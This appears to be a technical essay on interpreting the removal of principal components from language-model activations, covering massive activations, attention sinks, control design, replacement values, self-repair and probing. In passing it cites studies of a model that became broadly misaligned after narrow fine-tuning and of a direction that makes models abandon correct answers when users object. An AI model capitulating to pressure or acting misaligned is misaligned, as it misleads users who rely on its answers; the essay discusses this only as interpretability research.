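| Pythia-6.9B | 2.968 | 3.379 | 3.271 | 2.969 |

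In Llama-3.1-8B, PC1 may not encode anything essential about the text. Replacing the activations' PC1 component with its overall mean makes the actual next token about 7.5 times less probable, while removing PC2 raises the loss by only 0.147 nats and removing random directions has almost no effect. But replacing the PC1 component with its mean for each position does not raise the loss, even though this still deletes every difference along PC1 between texts at the same position.

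Replacing the PC1 coordinate with its mean at each position works in Llama because its software puts the same start marker at the front of every text. Nothing precedes the marker, so its activation is always the same, and the mean at the first position restores its coordinate exactly. At later positions, the mean is close to the ordinary tokens' values. GPT-2's texts begin with different tokens, but the PC1 coordinates of those tokens are evidently similar enough for the mean to work in GPT-2 too.

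In Qwen-2.5-7B, replacing each token's coordinate with the mean for its position undoes only about two thirds of the damage. Position predicts where the massive activation is in Llama, but in Qwen its location also depends on the text. Suppose that at position 20, 2% of texts have a full stop with a coordinate of 1,000 and the rest have ordinary tokens with coordinates near zero. The mean there is about 20, so mean replacement reduces the full stop's coordinate from 1,000 to 20, which destroys its massive activation, and raises the ordinary tokens' coordinates from about zero to 20.

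Setting PC1 to its overall mean may shift ordinary tokens considerably. By the formula for PC1's share, Qwen's extreme tokens lie about 220 units from the centre of the others, where one unit is an ordinary token's typical distance from that centre. The extreme tokens make up 1.9% of the sample, so they pull the overall mean about four units away from the centre. Every ordinary token would therefore move by about four units. Using the means at later positions would still move them by more than one unit.

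The damage could therefore come from losing the massive activations, from shifting the activations of ordinary tokens, or from both. Delisle and Tan also tested edits confined to the first position or to later ones, which could distinguish between these causes in Llama, but their paper gives no figures for them.

Another of their experiments shows that losing the massive activation can be enough to raise the loss sharply. They deleted the PC1 direction from the output of the second layer's feed-forward network in Llama-3.1-8B, without adding a mean. The loss rose from 2.600 to 10.910, close to the 11.8 that a model would score by giving every token in the vocabulary the same probability. Deleting a random direction there changed nothing. Restoring the original PC1 coordinate at the middle layer lowered the loss only to 10.819, so the layers in between evidently depend on it. The same kind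 of edit raised Qwen's loss to 10.111 but did not harm GPT-2 at either of the two early layers tested.

### How much content PC1 holds

For Llama, the results suggest that next-token prediction on ordinary text depends on the difference along PC1 between the start marker and the other tokens, but on hardly anything else along that direction. Tests with probes are consistent with this. Delisle and Tan trained classifiers to recognise sentiment, news topics and emotions from Llama-3.1-8B activations averaged over each text. Across four tasks, the classifiers averaged 86.41% accuracy with the whole activation, 86.40% without PC1, and 38% with PC1 alone, barely better than the 35% expected from guessing.

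PC1 largely identifies the tokens that can act as sinks, but it doesn't measure how strongly later tokens attend to them. In seven of the eight models tested, a linear prediction from PC1 explained less than 2% of the variation in later tokens' attention to the first token. The exception was Gemma-2-9B, at 13%.

Deleting the variation along PC1 could still affect rare tokens without visibly changing the average loss. If it raised the loss by 1 nat on one token in 5,000, the average would rise by only 0.0002 nats, too little to show in a table with three decimal places. The texts also came from Wikipedia, which doesn't contain chat openings such as "Sure!". The test therefore can't rule out that PC1 influences the format of a chat model's answers.

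For Qwen, the remaining 1.86 nats of damage may come from massive activations whose positions vary between texts, so this damage is not evidence that PC1 carries meaning. Editing only the ordinary tokens, and leaving the extreme ones intact wherever they occur, would test whether the ordinary tokens' coordinates along PC1 also matter.

### The link with word frequency

A leading component can also reflect how common a word is. In *All-but-the-Top*, Mu and Viswanath (2017) studied word embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector regardless of context. They found that the vectors shared a large mean and that the top two components were strongly related to word frequency. Their method subtracts the mean and deletes the leading components. Unlike top-K removal in a language model, it doesn't add the mean back.

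*Unsupervised Post-processing of Word Vectors via Conceptor Negation* (2018) explains that a word's frequency arguably has little to do with its meaning, so removing frequency information should make similarity scores reflect meaning better. Mu and Viswanath reported consistent improvements from their method. The directions with the most variance in word embeddings could therefore obscure meaning.

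The connection between PC1 and token frequency is less straightforward in a language model's middle layers. In Pythia-1.4B, Delisle and Tan found a rank correlation of about 0.54 between a token's frequency and how far its PC1 coordinate was from the mean. Yet a linear prediction of log frequency from PC1 explained only 0.2% of the variation, while one from the rest of the activation explained 93%. Both results can hold because a rank correlation depends only on the order of the tokens, whereas a few massive activations can dominate a linear fit. Nearly all the linearly readable information about frequency lies outside PC1, but the correlation alone could lead a researcher to call PC1 a frequency component.

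Frequency plays a clearer role in the last layer. Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, looked for coordinates there with extreme values on at least half of 50,000 passages. These outlier dimensions differ from massive activations, which occur only at a few tokens and mostly in the middle layers. Setting the outlier dimensions to zero had the following effects on next-token accuracy and on the number of different tokens that the model predicted:

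| Model | Outlier dimensions | Accuracy before and after | Different tokens before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-12B | 36 | 43.0% → 34.3% | 7,504 → 11,116 |
| Llama-3-8B | 12 | 49.2% → 41.8% | 8,034 → 12,030 |
| Qwen-14B | 38 | 49.9% → 32.2% | 8,171 → 11,233 |
| Gemma-9B | 6 | 48.4% → 48.0% | 8,229 → 8,539 |
| Stable-12B | 23 | 49.4% → 30.2% | 8,029 → 1,821 |

In the first three models, predictions became more varied and less accurate. Gemma-9B barely changed, and Stable-12B predicted fewer different tokens. Setting the same number of randomly chosen dimensions to zero never changed accuracy by more than 0.1%. When Macocco and colleagues instead kept only the 36 outlier dimensions of Pythia-12B, it predicted "the" for 15,272 of the 50,000 passages. These dimensions evidently make common tokens more likely, and the other dimensions outweigh them when a rarer word fits better.

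Removing principal components from the last layer would have a slightly different effect. If an outlier dimension has the value 50 in every context, it has no variance and belongs entirely to the mean, which top-K removal keeps. Only its variation between contexts can contribute to a component. If removing a late component leads to rarer words, the component may have adjusted the model's general preference for common ones. Comparing the average frequency of the tokens chosen before and after the edit would show whether the words become rarer. This explanation is less likely at layer 12, since most of the last layer's outlier dimensions are not outliers in earlier layers.

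### Samples of last prompt tokens

Liu and colleagues took activations from the last token of each prompt, which excludes the first position, where massive activations typically occur. In Llama-2-7B, they also typically occur at the first delimiter, which normally comes well before the end of a multiple-choice question. The sample therefore probably contains no massive activations. If the template token that ends every prompt did carry one, its value would be nearly constant across prompts, so centring would remove most of it.

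If PC1 holds 97% of the variance, all the other components share the remaining 3%, so PC1's eigenvalue is at least 32 times the second. Liu and colleagues mention nearly identical eigenvalues. If those belong to components within layer 12, massive activations can't have dominated their sample.

A mixed sample is riskier. Suppose a researcher collects 500 prompts without a template, and five of them end in their first full stop. If those five activations lie 100 units from the others, PC1 accounts for 99% of the variance and only separates those five prompts from the rest. The researcher might notice that all five are short statements and wrongly conclude that PC1 separates statements from questions.

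Sinks could also indirectly affect a sample of last-token activations. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues compared prompts that produced strong and weak sinks and found that attention to the start marker differed mainly in the middle and last layers. A head that attends less to the marker attends more to other tokens and may add a larger update to the last token's vector. A leading component could therefore reflect how much the heads draw on the prompt as a whole, rather than its topic or format. Correlating each prompt's coordinate along the component with its last token's attention to the first position would test this.

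Prompts can also differ along PC1 because of properties such as their length and number of line breaks. If long prompts all have high coordinates and short ones all have low coordinates, we can't tell from the sample whether PC1 reflects length or something else that long prompts have in common. Using prompts of equal length would separate these explanations.

### What to measure before giving PC1 a meaning

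The variance shares of the first ten components at the edited layer are easy to compute. In Pythia-160M's seventh layer, PC1 explains 92% of the variance and PC2 only 0.7%, which strongly suggests massive activations. A PC1 that explains 15% is less suspicious, but it could still reflect prompt length or a smaller group of unusual tokens.

The researcher can calculate the mean and spread of the PC1 coordinate at each position. If the coordinate is 900 at the first position in every text and between −2 and 2 everywhere else, PC1 marks the first position, regardless of how removing it changes the generated text. If the mean varies little with position but a few tokens have values near 900, the researcher can list the fifty tokens with the most extreme coordinates, along with the surrounding text, to see whether they are mostly full stops and line breaks. If the sample contains only the last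 token of each prompt, the researcher needs the same list, with prompt length in place of position.

The researcher should also recompute the components without the extreme-norm activations. A cosine near 1 or −1 between the old and new PC1 means that the extreme tokens did not determine the original direction. If the cosine is near zero, the new PC1 is a different direction and needs its own removal experiment. The new PC1 may also explain far less of the variance than the original, which would make its direction less stable.

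Finally, the removal can be run twice with the original PC1, once on only the extreme tokens and once on only the ordinary tokens. For the second run, the mean should also come from ordinary tokens, so that the edit doesn't push them towards the massive activations. If "Sure!" disappears from the answers only in the first run, the likely cause is a damaged sink. If it disappears only in the second, the loss of massive activations can't be the cause, and PC1 may still encode the format.

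## Controls for damage, replacement values and compensation

Later layers learn to process the activations that earlier layers normally produce. An edit can move an activation to a place where normal ones never lie, and the later layers may then handle it badly, whatever the removed components encoded. Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024), in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, split the harm from an ablation into two parts: the information that the model loses, and the noise that the unusual activation adds. Only the first part is evidence about what the removed directions encoded. Later layers can also make up for some of the loss, which hides it. Roughly,

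observed effect = lost content + damage − compensation

Suppose losing the content has an effect of 0.5 nats. If there is no damage and the model compensates fully, the observed effect is zero and the component looks irrelevant. If losing the content contributes only 0.1 nats but damage adds 0.9, with no compensation, the observed effect is 1 nat and the component looks essential. The three terms also influence each other, so no single run can separate them, but controls can put limits on each.

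### Why random directions of equal rank are a weak control

Removing K random directions is the obvious control for removing the K leading components, but it usually changes the activations much less. On average, a random K-dimensional subspace holds K/d of a d-dimensional activation's squared deviation from the mean. For three directions out of 4,096, that is 0.07%. If the top three components hold 60%, or about 820 times as much, removing them moves the activation about 29 times as far (the square root of 820). An activation 10 units from the mean would move 7.7 units when it loses the top three components and 0.27 units when it loses three random directions. If only the first edit changes the text, the reason may be that it is larger. Delisle and Tan's random-direction control, which barely changed the loss, has the same weakness.

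Comparing against the removal of a random direction can produce very large ratios. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) removed directions associated with particular concepts and measured how much this reduced the separation between activations with and without the concept. Removing the concept directions reduced the separation by 66.3% on average, about 2,550 times as much as removing a typical random direction. But by chance, a random direction accounts for only about 1/d of the separation, where d is the number of dimensions. In a model with 4,096 dimensions, 66.3% divided by 1/4,096 is about 2,700, so the large ratio mostly follows from the 66.3% and the number of dimensions.

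*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) studies a model that became broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on bad data from a narrow domain. Removing a particular subspace during generation eliminated 36% of the misaligned behaviour, while removing a random subspace of the same rank eliminated none. The paper acknowledges that the random subspace was not matched to the removed one in the share of the residual stream it carries.

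A weak control can still expose a poor measure. In *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026), researchers removed one direction at all 80 layers of a model to test whether it was necessary for a response pattern that they call derailing. They did this on two sets of 50 answers, and repeated it with a random direction:

| | Derailed answers, first set | Derailed answers, second set |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | 21 | 23 |
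| Random direction removed | 19 | 23 |
| Fitted direction removed | 9 | 5 |

Removing the random direction hardly affected derailing, but it changed the text of 42 answers in the first set and 44 in the second. These shares are close to the 83% of answers that changed in the Llama-2 experiment after Liu and colleagues removed the first component. The results aren't directly comparable, because editing 80 layers gives a small disturbance many more chances to alter a token. But since removing a random direction can change this many answers, a researcher needs to count a specific change, such as a lost template, in the control answers too.

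### Matching the distance moved

A better control moves each activation as far as the real removal does. Draw a random matrix R with d rows and K columns, where the columns have length one and lie at right angles to each other and to the leading components. Then use

h′ = h − R V_Kᵀ (h − m)

One control takes the K coordinates that the real removal would delete and subtracts the same amounts along K random directions. The change has the same rank as the real removal and moves every activation exactly as far. If the real removal would shift two prompts in the same way, the control also shifts them in the same way as each other.

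The control may do more damage than the removal because it adds variation instead of taking it away. Suppose an activation's squared distance from the mean is 100, of which 60 lies along the top three components. The removal reduces the squared distance to 40, so the distance falls from 10 to 6.3. The control raises the squared distance to about 160, so the distance rises to about 12.6. If the removal still changes the template much more often than the control does, the evidence for a specific effect is strong. If the control changes it just as often, the result is harder to interpret, because the two edits may have changed the template for different reasons.

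Uniformly random directions make this worse, because the model's activations hardly vary along most of them. Drawing R from the space spanned by components 4 to 100, for example, limits the control to directions along which the activations vary at least somewhat.

Removing lower-ranked components avoids adding variation altogether. Components 4 to 6 match the top three in rank but usually hold much less variance. One can't make up the difference by removing more of them, because if the top three hold 60%, all the others together hold only 40%. It is easier to weaken the main edit:

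h′ = h − λ V_K V_Kᵀ (h − m)

Suppose the top three components hold 60% of the variance and components 4 to 23 hold 15%. Removing the top three at half strength (λ = 0.5) moves activations towards the mean by an average squared distance of 0.25 × 60% = 15% of the variance. The control, which deletes components 4 to 23 completely, moves them equally far. It also alters twenty directions rather than three, which should make it more likely to change the template. If only the weakened edit changes the template, neither distance nor the number of directions explains the result.

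*Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) applies displacement matching to neurons instead of components. The researchers took neurons that seemed specific to one language and set each to its average over other languages. As a control, they moved random neurons in the same layers by the same number of standard deviations. In SmolLM3-3B-Base, the measured damage to the target language was 1.395 for the selected neurons and 0.010 for the random ones. Halving the shift of the random neurons reduced their effect to 0.005. In Llama-3.1-8B, the random shifts damaged the target language and the others equally.

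This choice of unit is harder for principal components because their standard deviations differ widely. If PC1 has a standard deviation of 30 and PC500 has one of 0.5, a shift of two standard deviations is 60 units along PC1 and one unit along PC500. Matching shifts in standard deviations keeps each coordinate within its usual range but makes the distances unequal. Matching them in distance would move the PC500 coordinate 120 standard deviations from its mean. Neither method is right in general, so a careful experiment would run both.

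A control can also match the damage itself. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared the removal of three particular attention heads from GPT-2 small with the removal of random sets of three. They searched 5,000 random sets and kept the 16 closest to the original in behavioural damage, change in the output distribution and depth in the network. In a component experiment, the researcher could scale the random shift until its average KL divergence on a fixed text equals that of the real removal. The two edits then disturb the predictions equally and differ only in what they change. This is probably the most informative control for a claim such as "the first component determines the format".

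### How many random draws

One random subspace may happen to be unusually harmless or harmful. With B independent draws, of which b have an effect at least as large as the real removal, the p-value is

p = (1 + b) / (B + 1)

The formula counts the real removal as one more draw because p is calculated as if the leading components were no different from random ones. Suppose removing PC1 changes the template in 62% of answers, and four of 99 matched random draws change it in at least 62%. Then p = (4 + 1)/(99 + 1) = 0.05. If no draw reaches 62%, p is 0.01, the smallest value possible with 99 draws. With the ten random directions per test in *Geometric Evolution Maps*, p can't be below 0.09, and with a single draw it can't be below 0.5.

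Testing one random subspace on a thousand prompts measures that subspace's effect precisely but reveals little about how much random subspaces differ in their effects. Measuring that variation requires testing more subspaces. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* used a single random subspace and reports that its confidence intervals for the random control therefore cover only variation between prompts.

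Testing several hypotheses requires more draws. A researcher who tries all seven combinations of the top three components has seven chances of a false positive. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, so 0.05 becomes about 0.007, and reaching that threshold requires at least 139 draws. If each combination has its own matched controls, 500 prompts would require 69,500 control answers per combination. Scoring fixed texts first takes less compute and shows which combinations are worth the full test.

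A small p-value means that random edits of the chosen kind rarely have as large an effect as removing the leading components. If the control is flawed, the p-value is flawed too, however many draws are taken. For example, an equal-rank control removes the same number of random directions, which changes the activations less, so even 10,000 draws would compare a large edit with small ones.

### Replacing the removed coordinates

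The amount of damage also depends on the value that replaces the removed coordinate. Suppose a coordinate has a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 2:

| Replacement | Typical shift | What it removes | What it can add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 50 | The deviation and the mean itself | A value far outside the normal range |
| Mean | 2 | All differences, including those between positions | A value that no real activation has |
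| Mean for the position | 2 or less | Differences between texts at the same position | The same problem, usually smaller |
| Value from another prompt | 2.8 | The link between the coordinate and this prompt | Information about the wrong prompt |

Zero replacement does the most harm here, and nearly all of that harm is unrelated to differences between prompts. If the mean is close to zero, zero replacement hardly differs from mean replacement.

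Mean replacement works badly when the coordinates form separate groups. If half the prompts have a coordinate of −10 and the other half +10, the mean is zero, a value that no prompt has. Zero might function as an undecided value in the later layers, or training might not have prepared those layers to handle it.

Replacing the coordinate with its mean at each position preserves any information it contains about position. This is useful if position has a structural role, as with the start marker in Llama-3.1-8B, where the per-position mean avoided the damage that the overall mean caused. But it also makes the per-position mean the wrong choice for testing whether the component encodes position.

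Resampling replaces each coordinate with its value from another prompt, called the donor, so each value is realistic on its own. When K components are replaced, all K values should come from the same donor to keep them consistent with each other, but they may still conflict with the rest of the activation. If the borrowed coordinates indicate French and the rest indicate English, a strange answer may reflect that conflict. The result also depends on the donor, so each prompt needs several. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, used 15 donors per prompt when they resampled the output of whole layers, and found large differences between donors.

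Pochinkov and colleagues compared replacement values directly. They replaced a randomly chosen half of the neurons in the attention parts of Mistral 7B, using the same neurons for each method. Besides zero, the mean and resampled values, they tried each neuron's most common value, which they call its peak:

| Replacement | Next-token accuracy | Cross-entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.1% | 1.89 |
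| Peak | 51.3% | 2.35 |
| Mean | 49.7% | 2.43 |
| Zero | 48.0% | 2.49 |
| Resampled | 17.9–27.0% | 4.52–5.88 |

Replacing the neurons' values with the peak, the mean or zero deletes the same information, because all three are constants. Any difference in their effects must therefore come from added noise. Replacement with the peak raised the loss by 0.46 nats, so the lost information accounts for at most that much, assuming that noise only adds to the loss. Replacement with zero raised it by 0.60 nats, of which at least 0.14 is noise. The 0.14 figure is uncertain because the results varied by 0.06 to 0.08 nats between random selections of neurons.

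Resampling did far more harm, but the replacement values came from random characters, random tokens and text that another model had generated at random. Values from a similar question would probably do less harm. No method was best in every case. In a vision model, the three constants gave statistically indistinguishable results, and in RoBERTa with 90% of the neurons replaced, values from random tokens gave a lower loss than any constant.

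The removal in the Llama-2 experiment would be worth repeating with replacement values from other OpenBookQA questions. If the template disappears both with these values and with the mean, the choice of replacement is less likely to be the cause.

Removing a coordinate can also make the model fall back on a default behaviour. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) removed a direction related to language at layer 24 of a small Qwen model that was writing mostly in Chinese. The share of Chinese characters fell from 89% to 18%. The paper interprets this as a fallback to English and does not conclude that the model needs this one direction to represent language. The rationales that Llama-2 wrote with three components removed could similarly be a default style.

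### How later layers hide a loss

In a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model answering factual questions, McGrath and colleagues found that, for most layers and prompts, removing a layer did less harm than the loss of its direct contribution to the scores would have done alone. They had expected at least as much harm, since removing a layer could also disrupt the layers that depend on it. In one example, they replaced the output of attention layer 18, and attention layer 20 then contributed more to the correct answer. They named this the Hydra effect. Late feed-forward networks that normally lowered the score of the top token also lowered it less after the ablation.

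Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured this self-repair for single attention heads on ordinary text:

self-repair = change in the token's score − change in the head's direct effect

If a head directly contributes 0.5 to the correct token's score, and removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, the rest of the model has compensated for the other 0.3. This compensation varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes the score rose after the removal, and sometimes it fell by more than the head's direct contribution, which Rushing and Nanda call downstream breakage.

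Some of this repair comes from the final normalisation. Removing a head's output usually shortens the final vector, so normalisation scales up what remains. For example, if removing a head lowers the correct token's score from 20 to 19.5 and normalisation then scales it up by 2%, the final score is 19.89, a net fall of 0.11 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda attribute possibly 30% of self-repair to normalisation. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) found that normalisation explained at most 4.5% in a different setting.

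Rescaling the scores can't restore a lost token under greedy decoding because it keeps their order, whereas compensation by attention components and feed-forward networks changes the order. Tracking individual scores may therefore give a different estimate of how much the model has recovered than comparing greedily decoded texts.

Compensation by other components can hide most of the effect of a removal. Gong and colleagues studied sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", which GPT-2 small should complete with "Mary". Three attention heads are mainly responsible for copying the right name, but removing all three lowered that name's lead over the wrong one, originally 2.57, by only 0.28 because eight other heads compensated. Removing all eleven heads did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the separate effects.

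Gong and colleagues describe such backups as dormant until the main heads fail. Ahmad and colleagues argue that the compensating parts are already active and work against the main signal. When the signal disappears, so does the opposition to it, which looks like a repair. To test this, they varied the signal gradually instead of deleting it. Four models judged whether statements were true or false, and one or two neurons in each carried about half of the signal for the verdict. Ahmad and colleagues set this signal to different strengths λ, from 1 (intact) through 0 (no difference between true and false) to −1 (reversed), and measured how much each later direction supported the verdict:

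support = a + γ λ

A direction with a negative slope γ is a counterweight, meaning that it supports the verdict less when the main signal is strong. For example, with a = 1 and γ = −3, its support is −2 in the intact model and +1 once the signal is gone. A researcher who compared only these two points would mistake the direction for a new source of support. Of 81 later directions, 68 had a slope that differed reliably from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. Lines fitted at three signal strengths predicted the results at strengths in between with a median error of 9% of the response range, so the directions responded gradually rather than switching on at a threshold.

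Seven of the ten testable heads in GPT-2 small followed the same rule on the sentences about names, and all seven were counterweights. This suggests that at least those heads provide constant opposition rather than acting as dormant backups. The study measured only single-word answers, so it doesn't show how the rule applies to longer generated ones.

Researchers can apply the same idea to component removal by running the edit at λ = 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 on a fixed text and plotting the top token's lead. A steady decline suggests that the model responds to the coordinate throughout its normal range. If the lead holds until λ = 0.75 and then collapses, damage is a more likely explanation.

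The earlier formula for a removal after the last layer also gives a rough estimate of the direct effect, which is how much the lead would fall if later layers didn't respond to the edit. If the estimate is 0.6 and the lead falls by 0.2, later layers have offset 0.4 of the loss. If the lead falls by 1.5, they have added 0.9 to the loss, either because they depended on the component or because the edit disrupted them.

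### Redundancy without repair

Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, shows that a model can seem to repair itself even if none of its parts respond to the ablation. In the theory, several parts each contribute to a score whose sign determines the answer. Patching a part with its value from another input changes the score by the difference between the part's contributions on the two inputs. Ablating the part to zero changes the score by its full contribution on the current input, and the size of one change does not limit the size of the other.

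For example, a model's answer might depend on the sign of a score that is the sum of two parts. Each part contributes 1 on input A and −0.5 on input B, so the scores are 2 and −1 and the answers differ. Patching either part from A into B raises B's score to 0.5 and flips the answer. Setting either part to zero raises B's score only to −0.5 and leaves the answer unchanged, so the same part looks decisive under patching and dispensable under ablation.

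The effect of mean replacement falls in between. Each part's mean over the two inputs is 0.25, so replacing one part raises B's score by 0.75, to −0.25, and the answer still doesn't change. Replacing both parts gives both inputs a score of 0.5, which flips B's answer and erases the difference between A and B. Similarly, PC2 and PC3 could each seem irrelevant when removed alone but have a large effect when removed together.

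Khemais also trained small transformers to answer the same question in two formats, and projected directions out of their weights. In one network, editing a single attention head produced one particular wrong answer on 93% of inputs in the first format, while the second format stayed 96% correct. When the feed-forward network of the same layer was edited as well, the model gave a wrong answer on 98% of inputs in the second format and was almost always correct in the first. Only one of five networks showed such a clear reversal, but that case shows that a larger removal can undo the effect of a smaller one, as in the Llama-2 example where "Sure!" appeared only after ten components were removed.

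Khemais's theory is only partly comparable to top-K removal, because it describes deleting the contributions of chosen parts, while top-K removal deletes everything along the chosen directions, whichever part produced it. The theory also assumes that contributions simply add together. In the trained networks, its predictions became less accurate as the parts interacted more strongly, with a rank correlation of −0.83 over 39 combinations of edits.

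### The subspace illusion

An edit can change the output through a direction that the model doesn't normally use. Makelov and colleagues described this as an interpretability illusion in 2023. Khemais notes that the usual tests of whether a direction is sufficient and necessary don't detect this illusion.

Deleting a direction can change a model's output even when the intact model does not use that direction to produce it. Suppose activations have two coordinates. The first is −1 for sentences with singular subjects and +1 for plural ones, but no later layer reads it. The second is 0 for every sentence, but later layers would choose "are" over "is" if it were positive. The mean activation is (0, 0). A researcher tests the diagonal direction (1, 1), which varies with grammatical number. Deleting a singular sentence's deviation from the mean along this diagonal moves its activation from (−1,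 0) to (−0.5, 0.5). The second coordinate is now positive, so the model writes "are".

Wu and colleagues replied that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions under this definition, and that the cases found in practice came from how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. Ahmad and colleagues still consider the question contested.

Principal components are partly protected from this illusion. In the example, the second coordinate has no variance, so PC1 is the first coordinate. Deleting it moves the sentence to (0, 0) and doesn't change the verb. In general, a component with nonzero variance is orthogonal to every direction with zero variance, so removing it can't move the sampled activations along any of those directions.

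The protection weakens if the sample is small or the test texts differ from it. Suppose the estimated PC1 is tilted by 8 degrees, to (0.99, 0.14), and an activation lies at (−100, 0). Removing the estimated component moves the activation to about (−2, 14). The slight error in direction produces a large value in the unused coordinate because the activation lay so far out along the true PC1. Comparing components estimated from two halves of the sample would reveal such a tilt. Matched random shifts lack this protection, which is another reason to draw them from the space of the other components.

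### Two recent experiments with controls

Glazer, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *Creativity and Hallucinations Share Mechanisms in LLMs*, asked whether the parts of a model that support creative writing also produce factual errors. They ablated parts of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct one at a time, where a part was one attention head or a quarter of one feed-forward network, by replacing its output at every token with its mean output. They picked the ten parts in each model whose ablation most reduced creativity in stories. They then ablated each of these while the model answered factual questions with deterministic decoding, and compared the change in accuracy with the change from ablating 200 randomly chosen parts.

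Several of the ten improved accuracy much more than the random parts did. This improvement helps rule out damage, since we would expect a damaged model to make more mistakes. Two other checks also suggest little damage. Perplexity on ordinary text, a measure of fluency, barely rose (from 6.50 to 6.51 in Qwen), and the answers were about as long as before. An experiment that removes principal components could use all of these checks, particularly the one on answer length.

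However, the random parts may have changed the activations less than the selected ones did. Glazer and colleagues chose the ten parts for their large effect on stories, so these may simply be more active than average. Testing ten parts on two sets of questions also makes twenty tests per model, for which a Bonferroni correction would require a p-value of 0.0025. That would take at least 399 controls, since 200 can't give a p-value below about 0.005.

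Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, looked for a direction that makes a model abandon a correct answer when the user objects. They removed it at every layer and counted how often the model switched to a wrong answer on questions that they had not used to find the direction:

| Model | How well the direction predicted switching (0.5 is chance) | Change in switching, percentage points | 95% interval |
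|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.778 | −4.8 | −8.3 to −1.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.710 | +1.4 | −2.0 to +4.8 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.632 | −2.1 | −5.9 to +2.1 |

The direction in the smallest model fell below the minimum of 0.70 set in advance, so it was rejected and ablated as a negative control.

Aamir and Bin Adil used a software control worth copying. Editing activations required different code from their usual generation program, and the two programs often gave different greedy answers with the same model. They therefore generated both the intact and the edited answers with the editing code, switching only the edit on or off. With that code, Llama-3.1-8B fell into repetitive loops in 13% of cases, equally often with and without the edit, compared with under 1% with the usual program. If the intact answers had come from the usual program, the loops would have looked like an effect of the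 removal. Aamir and Bin Adil also used 32-bit arithmetic, after finding that 16-bit formats changed about one in ten of the outcomes they were counting.

To calculate the intervals, they repeatedly drew whole questions at random, with replacement, and recomputed the change each time. Answers to the same question under different objections resemble each other, so treating them as independent would make the intervals too narrow. With four answers per question and a correlation of 0.5 between them, the correct interval is about 1.6 times as wide as one that assumes independence. The same applies to a component experiment that uses several versions of each question.

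The negative control is less convincing. Aamir and Bin Adil take the lack of effect in Qwen2.5-1.5B as evidence that the removal doesn't just disturb the model generally. But the interval for the smaller model includes −4.8, the effect in Qwen2.5-7B, and the two results differ by only about one standard error. The smaller model may also react differently to disturbances. Removing matched random directions from Qwen2.5-7B would have tested whether the drop in switching was specific to the chosen direction.

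## Whether the information is gone and whether the model used it

A matched control can show that removing the leading components changes the text in a way that other edits of the same size don't, but it can't show that the model lost a particular piece of information, such as the language of a question. That information may remain along other directions, and the text may have changed only because later layers processed the altered activations incorrectly. Testing whether the information remains requires a probe, and testing whether the model used it requires measuring the model's output.

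### Frozen and retrained probes

Suppose activations have two coordinates, with French prompts near (1, 1) and English prompts near (−1, −1). A probe might learn to use only the first coordinate, classifying a prompt as French when that coordinate is positive. If a researcher then removes the first coordinate, this frozen probe, whose weights were fitted before the edit, can no longer tell the languages apart. Its failure shows only that one way of reading the language from the activations has stopped working. A retrained probe, which the researcher fits to the edited activations, would learn to use the second coordinate and classify every prompt correctly.

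A frozen probe can fail even if the edit destroys no information. Adding the same vector to every activation preserves the differences between prompts, but may push every prompt to one side of the probe's threshold. Replacing the removed coordinates with zero instead of their mean adds such a shift. A retrained probe learns a new threshold.

The model's later layers, like a frozen probe, were trained on unedited activations. An edit can therefore change the model's answer even when a retrained probe can still recover the information perfectly.

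Either probe needs test prompts from outside its training set. With a few hundred prompts and 4,096 coordinates, a linear probe can almost always fit its training labels perfectly, even if the labels are random.

### Language after the removal of language directions

*Beyond Accuracy*, by Shaanil Punglia and colleagues, applies both tests to directions associated with language in four open models of seven to nine billion parameters. The researchers recorded the activation at the last prompt token for the 7,500 MATH training problems in English and ten other languages. They estimated language directions at each layer in two ways. The mean-based method averages the activations for each language and decomposes the eleven averages, which gives at most ten directions. The within-problem method subtracts from each activation the problem's average over its translations, scales the remainders to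 equal length, and computes their principal components.

For comparison, they also computed principal components from all the activations without using the language labels. These unlabelled components are close to what top-K removal deletes. On MGSM, the second collection of problems, ten unlabelled components captured 26.5% of the difference between translations of the same problem in R1-Distill and 34.6% in GLM-Z1, at the layer where the mean-based directions captured least. The mean-based directions captured slightly less there (24.0% and 32.8%). A sample that mixes languages can therefore produce leading components related to language.

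Punglia and colleagues then removed ten directions from the MGSM activations at one middle layer of each model, and had probes identify which of the eleven languages each prompt was in:

| Model | Frozen, mean-based | Frozen, within-problem | Frozen, unlabelled | Frozen, random | Retrained, all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35.7% | 44.1% | 36.4% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3-8B | 24.3% | 29.6% | 18.6% | 100% | 100% |
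| R1-Distill-7B | 94.6% | 92.5% | 99.2% | 100% | 100% |
| GLM-Z1-9B | 33.7% | 49.4% | 29.1% | 100% | 100% |

The retrained probes' accuracy stayed above 99.7% at every layer, number of directions and strength that the researchers tried, while guessing would score about 9%. This rules out the conclusion a researcher might have drawn from the frozen probes alone, that the edit erased most of the language information in three of the models.

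Frozen accuracy doesn't reliably measure how much an edit removes. In R1-Distill, it rose from 92.5% to 99.5% when the number of within-problem directions removed increased from ten to a hundred. A drop in frozen accuracy also doesn't show that the removed directions were specific to language, because removing the unlabelled components lowered it even further in Qwen3 and GLM-Z1. The perfect scores after random removal are weak evidence too, since ten random directions hold very little of the activation.

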